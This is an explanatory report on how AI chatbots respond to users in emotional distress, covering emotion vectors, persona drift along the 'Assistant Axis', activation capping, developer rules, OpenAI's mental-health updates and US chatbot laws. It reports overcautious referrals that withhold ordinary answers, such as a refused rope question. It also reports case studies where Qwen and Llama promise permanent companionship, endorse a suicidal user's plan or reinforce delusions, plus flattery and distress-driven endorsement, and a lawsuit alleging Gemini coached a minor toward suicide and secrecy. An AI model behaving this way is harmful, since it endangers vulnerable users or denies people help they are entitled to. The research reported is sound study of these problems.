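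None of these results show that Claude feels love or sadness. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and they say these don't imply subjective experience. The same vectors also become active when Claude reads or writes about a fictional character, so an active "loving" vector doesn't mean that Claude loves the user.

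Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats this caution. It also argues that avoiding all psychological language has a drawback, since "desperate" can refer to a measurable pattern with measurable effects. That argument seems reasonable as long as the word refers to the pattern.

The name "loving" needs particular care because that vector, which matters most for comforting replies, depends more than most on the text used to find it. When the researchers extracted vectors from dialogues instead of stories, the two sets agreed well for most emotions but much less well for "loving" and "calm".

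### Do other models have emotion vectors?

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. Again, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Their positions on this scale correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Since this Gemma model was never trained as an assistant, the result supports the view that pretraining supplies the basic map of emotions.

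The vectors were much better at finding emotional passages than emotional words. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the token with the strongest activation in a large collection of text was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Among the top documents that contained the emotion's name, the activation peaked on that word in only 9 of 148. Claims about what a vector does at a particular word therefore deserve some suspicion.

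Hollowell didn't test steering, and Gemma 2 is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports steering experiments on three models that process both images and text, including Qwen3-VL. Adding an emotion's vector made the models more likely to name that emotion and less likely to name others, while adding random vectors had little effect. This extends the causal evidence to other models, but naming an emotion is much simpler than replying to someone who feels it.

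### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model is from its usual persona, which is broader than the particular emotions that emotion vectors describe. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. The Assistant Axis is the direction they got by subtracting the average activation for these characters from the average for the model's normal persona. In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other.

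To see how models move along this axis, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of a tested model with a simulated user, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems of the sort people take to therapy, and the philosophy of AI. The three tested models stayed close to their normal position when discussing code or writing. When discussing emotional problems or the philosophy of AI, all three moved well away from the Assistant end, whichever model played the user. The researchers call this persona drift.

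Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it. One simulated user, for example, said that their hands had shaken badly in a pottery class. Demands that the models describe their own experience had the same effect.

The user's latest message mattered more than the word "drift" implies, since that word suggests a gradual slide. The message's meaning accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position during the next reply (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The first figure may be high partly because the analysis combined all four subjects, so an equation that could only distinguish coding questions from confessions would already predict the position fairly well. Still, a model's position, like the emotion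 vectors, seems to depend largely on what the user has just written.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop models from moving too far, called activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of *h* onto *v*, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. The method steers the model only when the projection is below τ, and only enough to raise it to τ. For example, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2, an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 and stays the same. An activation of (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1, which is 1 too low, so the formula adds one *v*. The result is (1.6, 1.3), which has a projection of 2.

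The researchers set the threshold τ at roughly the model's average position when it acts as the Assistant. They applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. If positions are spread fairly evenly around that average, capping will also slightly adjust many ordinary replies.

#### What it did in emotional conversations

In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen promised "I will be with you forever", supported a plan to live off-grid and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen still offered emotional support but gently encouraged contact with other people.

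Llama responded cautiously at first to a user who was growing attached to it, but later claimed to have a special relationship with them. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. In a third conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them that the user was a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With capping, Qwen didn't reinforce this belief.

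These are single conversations, and the simulated users' messages stayed the same whatever the capped model wrote. A real user might have argued with the new replies or left. Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies were the best possible.

With the chosen settings, capping did not reduce either model's overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The emotional intelligence test, which had 171 problems, did not measure whether a grieving person would find a capped reply as comforting as an ordinary one.

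### Is drift a fault?

Some movement away from the usual persona is probably just an appropriate change of tone. A model might well sound cold if it answered news of a father's death in the same state as a question about a spreadsheet. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual persona, not how badly it behaves. Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when it played an angel and when it played a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

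Leaving the default persona can make a model less likely to take the user's side, as Chi and colleagues found with their therapist persona. The default is also probably not a precise standard. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the argument that post-training leaves the assistant as an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from many sources. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the Assistant.

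However, models that drift in therapy-like conversations may not be becoming more like therapists. When Lu and colleagues steered models without post-training towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists and consultants. A good counsellor's manner may therefore be closer to the Assistant's than to that of the companion that promised to stay forever. The capped replies are consistent with this, since they remained supportive without encouraging isolation.

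Drift matters most when the model's judgement changes along with its tone. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes an experiment in which users proposed premature decisions to six commercial models. The essential facts stayed the same, but some users expressed distress. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average endorsement score rose from 27.9 for neutral users to 41.8 for distressed ones. The score for Claude Opus didn't change significantly, so a model can respond to someone's distress without becoming more likely to approve their plan.

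The experiment didn't measure internal activity, so it can't link the extra endorsement to the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues measured average drift across many conversations, but their examples of harm to emotional users come from a few case studies. Clinicians could rate ordinary therapy-like replies from different points on the axis, without knowing the positions. If the ratings fell steadily as drift increased, drift would be a useful warning sign. If they fell only beyond a certain point, developers would need to set the cap there rather than at the model's average.

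It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the assistants most people use. The three models that drifted were not frontier models and did not use step-by-step reasoning, and the work on emotion vectors in other models doesn't test drift or capping.

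## Can developers adjust the tone, and what does it cost?

Developers can change how a model talks to people in distress, and often do. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to "shift into supportive, empathic language" when someone mentions hurting themselves, so at least part of the change in tone is deliberate. Companies mostly adjust tone through written rules, retraining and system prompts, while activation capping is still a research technique. Their tests mainly count the bad replies a change prevents, which leaves out people who valued the old tone or who get a crisis message they didn't need.

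### The written rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its published rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

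The new version drops most of the old rules about style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them similar in substance, but he objects to the loss of passages on kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). He also quotes a passage in which the model can mention that a user might regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. With the sister who wants to cut off her brother after the funeral, the model could ask whether she wants to wait a day, then help with the message if she still wants to send it.

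The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) had detailed instructions for conversations about mental health. It told the model to acknowledge feelings, help the user feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem, and never change the subject or end the conversation. It also ruled out unrealistic reassurance, diagnoses and pretending to know what the user is going through, all of which therapists learn to avoid.

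In one example, a user writes that they might kill themselves. OpenAI classed the reply "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", followed by a crisis line, as a violation. The approved reply also gives a crisis line, but it first acknowledges how painful it is to feel that you have let people down, so the two replies differ mainly in tone. Even the approved reply is weak by a crisis counsellor's standards, because it contains no questions for the user.

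The supportive manner was a default, so users who found it cloying could ask for bluntness, but nobody could switch off the rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe another fixed rule, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion.

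Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may frame things compassionately but shouldn't tell even white lies. Google set out its aims for Gemini in a much shorter post, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
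| Warmth | Acknowledge feelings without claiming to know what the user is going through | Respond with empathy and be honest about being an AI | Encourage people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm |
| Frankness | Don't tell people what they want to hear | Choose a kind emphasis, but don't mislead | Gently separate the user's experience from objective fact |
| Reliance | Support users' ties with other people | Give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it | With minors, don't simulate intimacy or express needs |
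| Referral | Suggest further support where appropriate, and urge immediate help in imminent danger | Suggest professional help by default, but let users turn this off if there are no signs of risk | Show a crisis contact button that stays for the rest of the conversation |

The three companies' stated aims are more alike than their models' behavior. All three want their models to show empathy without agreeing, and to help people in danger reach human help. But when Nepal and colleagues' simulated user refused that help, Claude models soon stopped suggesting it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through almost ten refusals. Google's button might ease this problem because it keeps the crisis line visible, which frees the model to ask why the person doesn't want to call.

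### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to better handle conversations involving possible psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance. With advice from its panel of more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies and used them to train the model and track its performance. The model was supposed to acknowledge fear without confirming a delusion, notice hints of suicide risk, and encourage contact with other people.

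To measure the results, OpenAI had a language model grade replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and estimated the change in real use.

| Area | Acceptable replies, automatic test (August version → October version) | Undesired replies, judged by clinicians (compared with GPT-4o) | Estimated faulty replies in real use (compared with the August version) |
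|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | −39% | −65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | −52% | −65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | −42% | −80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the more exact scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health, and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. Asterisks mark the two August scores because OpenAI created these tests after the August model launched and then ran them on it. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models didn't handle well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent typical traffic, so the score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling nearly three-quarters of its conversations with people in psychosis.

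Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two models each handle 90% of conversations well, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second about 0.9, though neither is better. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion in OpenAI's tests must be smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the rise from 0.273.

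Failures on the automatic mental health test fell by about 90% (from 72.7% to 7.4%), but the clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have made the improvement look larger, since OpenAI had already reported that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. One likely reason for the gap is that the model learned from the same guides that defined success on the automatic test. Clinicians can also object to things the guides don't cover, such as a reply that follows every rule but sounds canned. The two tests also used different conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

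Most of the other safety scores in the addendum also rose after the update, including those for harassment and sexual content. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. These changes are small, and any part of the update could have caused them, but they are in the same direction as the losses Ibrahim and colleagues found after training models to be warm.

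These measures show only that the new replies came closer to what OpenAI and its clinicians wanted, not whether the people who received them felt better or contacted anyone. Similarly, the halving of Claude's sycophancy rate after its relationship retraining shows only that its replies came closer to what its developer wanted.

### Noticing risk that builds up over time

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a crisis line number when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI's October model stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but it could still miss a risk spread across separate chats.

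OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation raises a serious concern. ChatGPT can consult them in later chats for a limited time. For example, a man might write on Monday that he can't see a reason to go on, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask what dose of his sleeping tablets is dangerous. On its own, that is a sensible safety question, but Monday's note gives ChatGPT reason to withhold the number and ask how he is.

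OpenAI reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50% and 16% respectively. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a reassuring rise from 60% to 90% or a rise from 20% to only 30%.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make the model treat an ordinary question as a warning sign, and the user might not know why its tone had changed. OpenAI tested for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. But people would hardly notice the notes' effect on everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe. Side effects are more likely for people who are sad but safe, such as a widow who once wrote that she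 wished she had gone first.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help with someone who opens a new chat every evening to ask whether the door is locked.

### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users, some of whom had used GPT-4o as a confidant, complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. GPT-4o was also the model behind the flattery episode that April. Silberling (2026) notes in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it had OpenAI's highest sycophancy score and was at the centre of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

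From that autumn, ChatGPT's router could pass the sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model than the one the user had chosen. After the October update, OpenAI sent those parts to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model that didn't use step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth might therefore write about a bad night and get a reply in a noticeably different tone. The switch may have made the advice safer, but it happened when the user was most likely to care which model was replying.

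OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date, though developers could still use it in their own products. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Thousands protested the removal online.

Protests can't show how many people the change harmed, because those with the strongest feelings are the most likely to post. The protests also combine several complaints, since a user might miss the warmth, the agreement, a familiar personality, the freedom to choose, or a model that was better at their work. A company could find out more by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups at different times and asking everyone about their mood, sleep and contact with other people.

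The nearest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which people assigned to colder versions of a model for a month had the same emotional health as those assigned to warmer ones. This suggests that a cooler assistant does the average person little harm. But the participants were new to the model and knew the trial would end after four weeks. Someone who has talked to the same voice every night for a year could respond quite differently to losing it, and that loss may resemble the second loss that griefbot users risk when a company changes its product.

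#### Repeated adjustments

OpenAI has kept changing the tone since then. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model's replies "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, then cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Those teasers are a milder version of the companion apps' hints that the user will miss something by leaving. General assistants have therefore used a similar hook, though not necessarily in reply to a goodbye.

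In October, OpenAI reduced flattering language in GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The notice doesn't say whether the Plus and Pro model already used less flattery.

ChatGPT's users can also pick a style and adjust its warmth themselves, which is reasonable because people disagree about what sounds cold. But in Chi and colleagues' experiment, a friend persona stated users' guesses as facts more often, and a warmer setting could bring back the old problem if it works the same way. Ideally, the setting would change how the model comforts people without changing which claims it treats as true.

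### Referrals that people don't want

More cautious models also refer more people to help they didn't ask for. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a user who has lost their job and can't afford the rent asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and recommends a crisis line. This reply seems right, given how serious a mistake could be, but a user who has to move out and wants to tie a mattress to a car will get no answer and may feel insulted.

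These mistakes are hard to avoid because real cases are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other messages would still raise about two false alarms for every real one. When the alarm is false, a gentle question does much less harm than a refusal. The man with the mattress could answer "Are you safe at the moment, or is this for the move?" in five seconds.

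A referral can also be correct but useless. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore a crisis line number or a suggestion to take a break. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have used AI for mental health advice, and many of them presumably can't afford the therapist a chatbot recommends. If the model's replies become curt or keep repeating the suggestion, these users may lose the comfort of the conversation without getting any other help. Anthropic's rule that users can turn off suggestions of professional help when there are no signs of risk, and OpenAI's 2025 rule that the model should never quit the conversation, both suit them better than a fixed script.

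No developer has published a count of these losses to compare with its safety scores. Developers could get one by asking users a day later whether a reply had helped, whether it had discouraged them from asking again, and whether they had talked to anyone else.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that act as therapists or companions. The laws mainly cover the chatbot's role and what it must disclose.

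| Law | In force since | What it requires | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces | Offering or advertising AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional; letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with a professional's clients or detect their emotions |
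| New York, law on AI companions | November 2025 | The companion must tell users that it isn't human, at the start and at least every three hours, and refer them to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts | Running a companion without a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts |
| California, SB 243 on companion chatbots | January 2026 | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and refer suicidal users to crisis services; it must remind users known to be minors every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break | Running a companion without a procedure to prevent content about suicide or self-harm; showing minors sexually explicit images |

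Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, people who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence, which limits how far a chatbot can present itself as a therapist.

None of these laws prohibits flattery or taking the user's side. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The Illinois law could even make the problem worse, since a company that wants to avoid any appearance of therapy may well choose a friend persona, which Chi and colleagues found leads to more endorsement.

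New York's definition of a companion has a similar side effect. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, keep up a dialogue about personal matters and ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Clinicians often want chatbots to ask more questions roughly like these. A developer could try to stay outside the definition by having its model ask fewer, but the duties that apply to companions are light enough that this would seldom be worthwhile.

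The reminders probably do little, since labelling replies as AI didn't significantly weaken the replies' influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A notice every three hours also reaches only people who talk for that long. They may need a break most, but participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day.

Plaintiffs are already using the California law. On 4 November 2026, two law firms sued Google on behalf of a 13-year-old girl who had used the Gemini-powered AI Mode in Google Search on her school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by one of those firms, alleges that the chatbot diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. No court has ruled on these claims. If the claim under the companion law goes ahead, the court may have to decide whether a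 search feature counts as a companion. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and general assistants can do both even when they aren't sold as companions.
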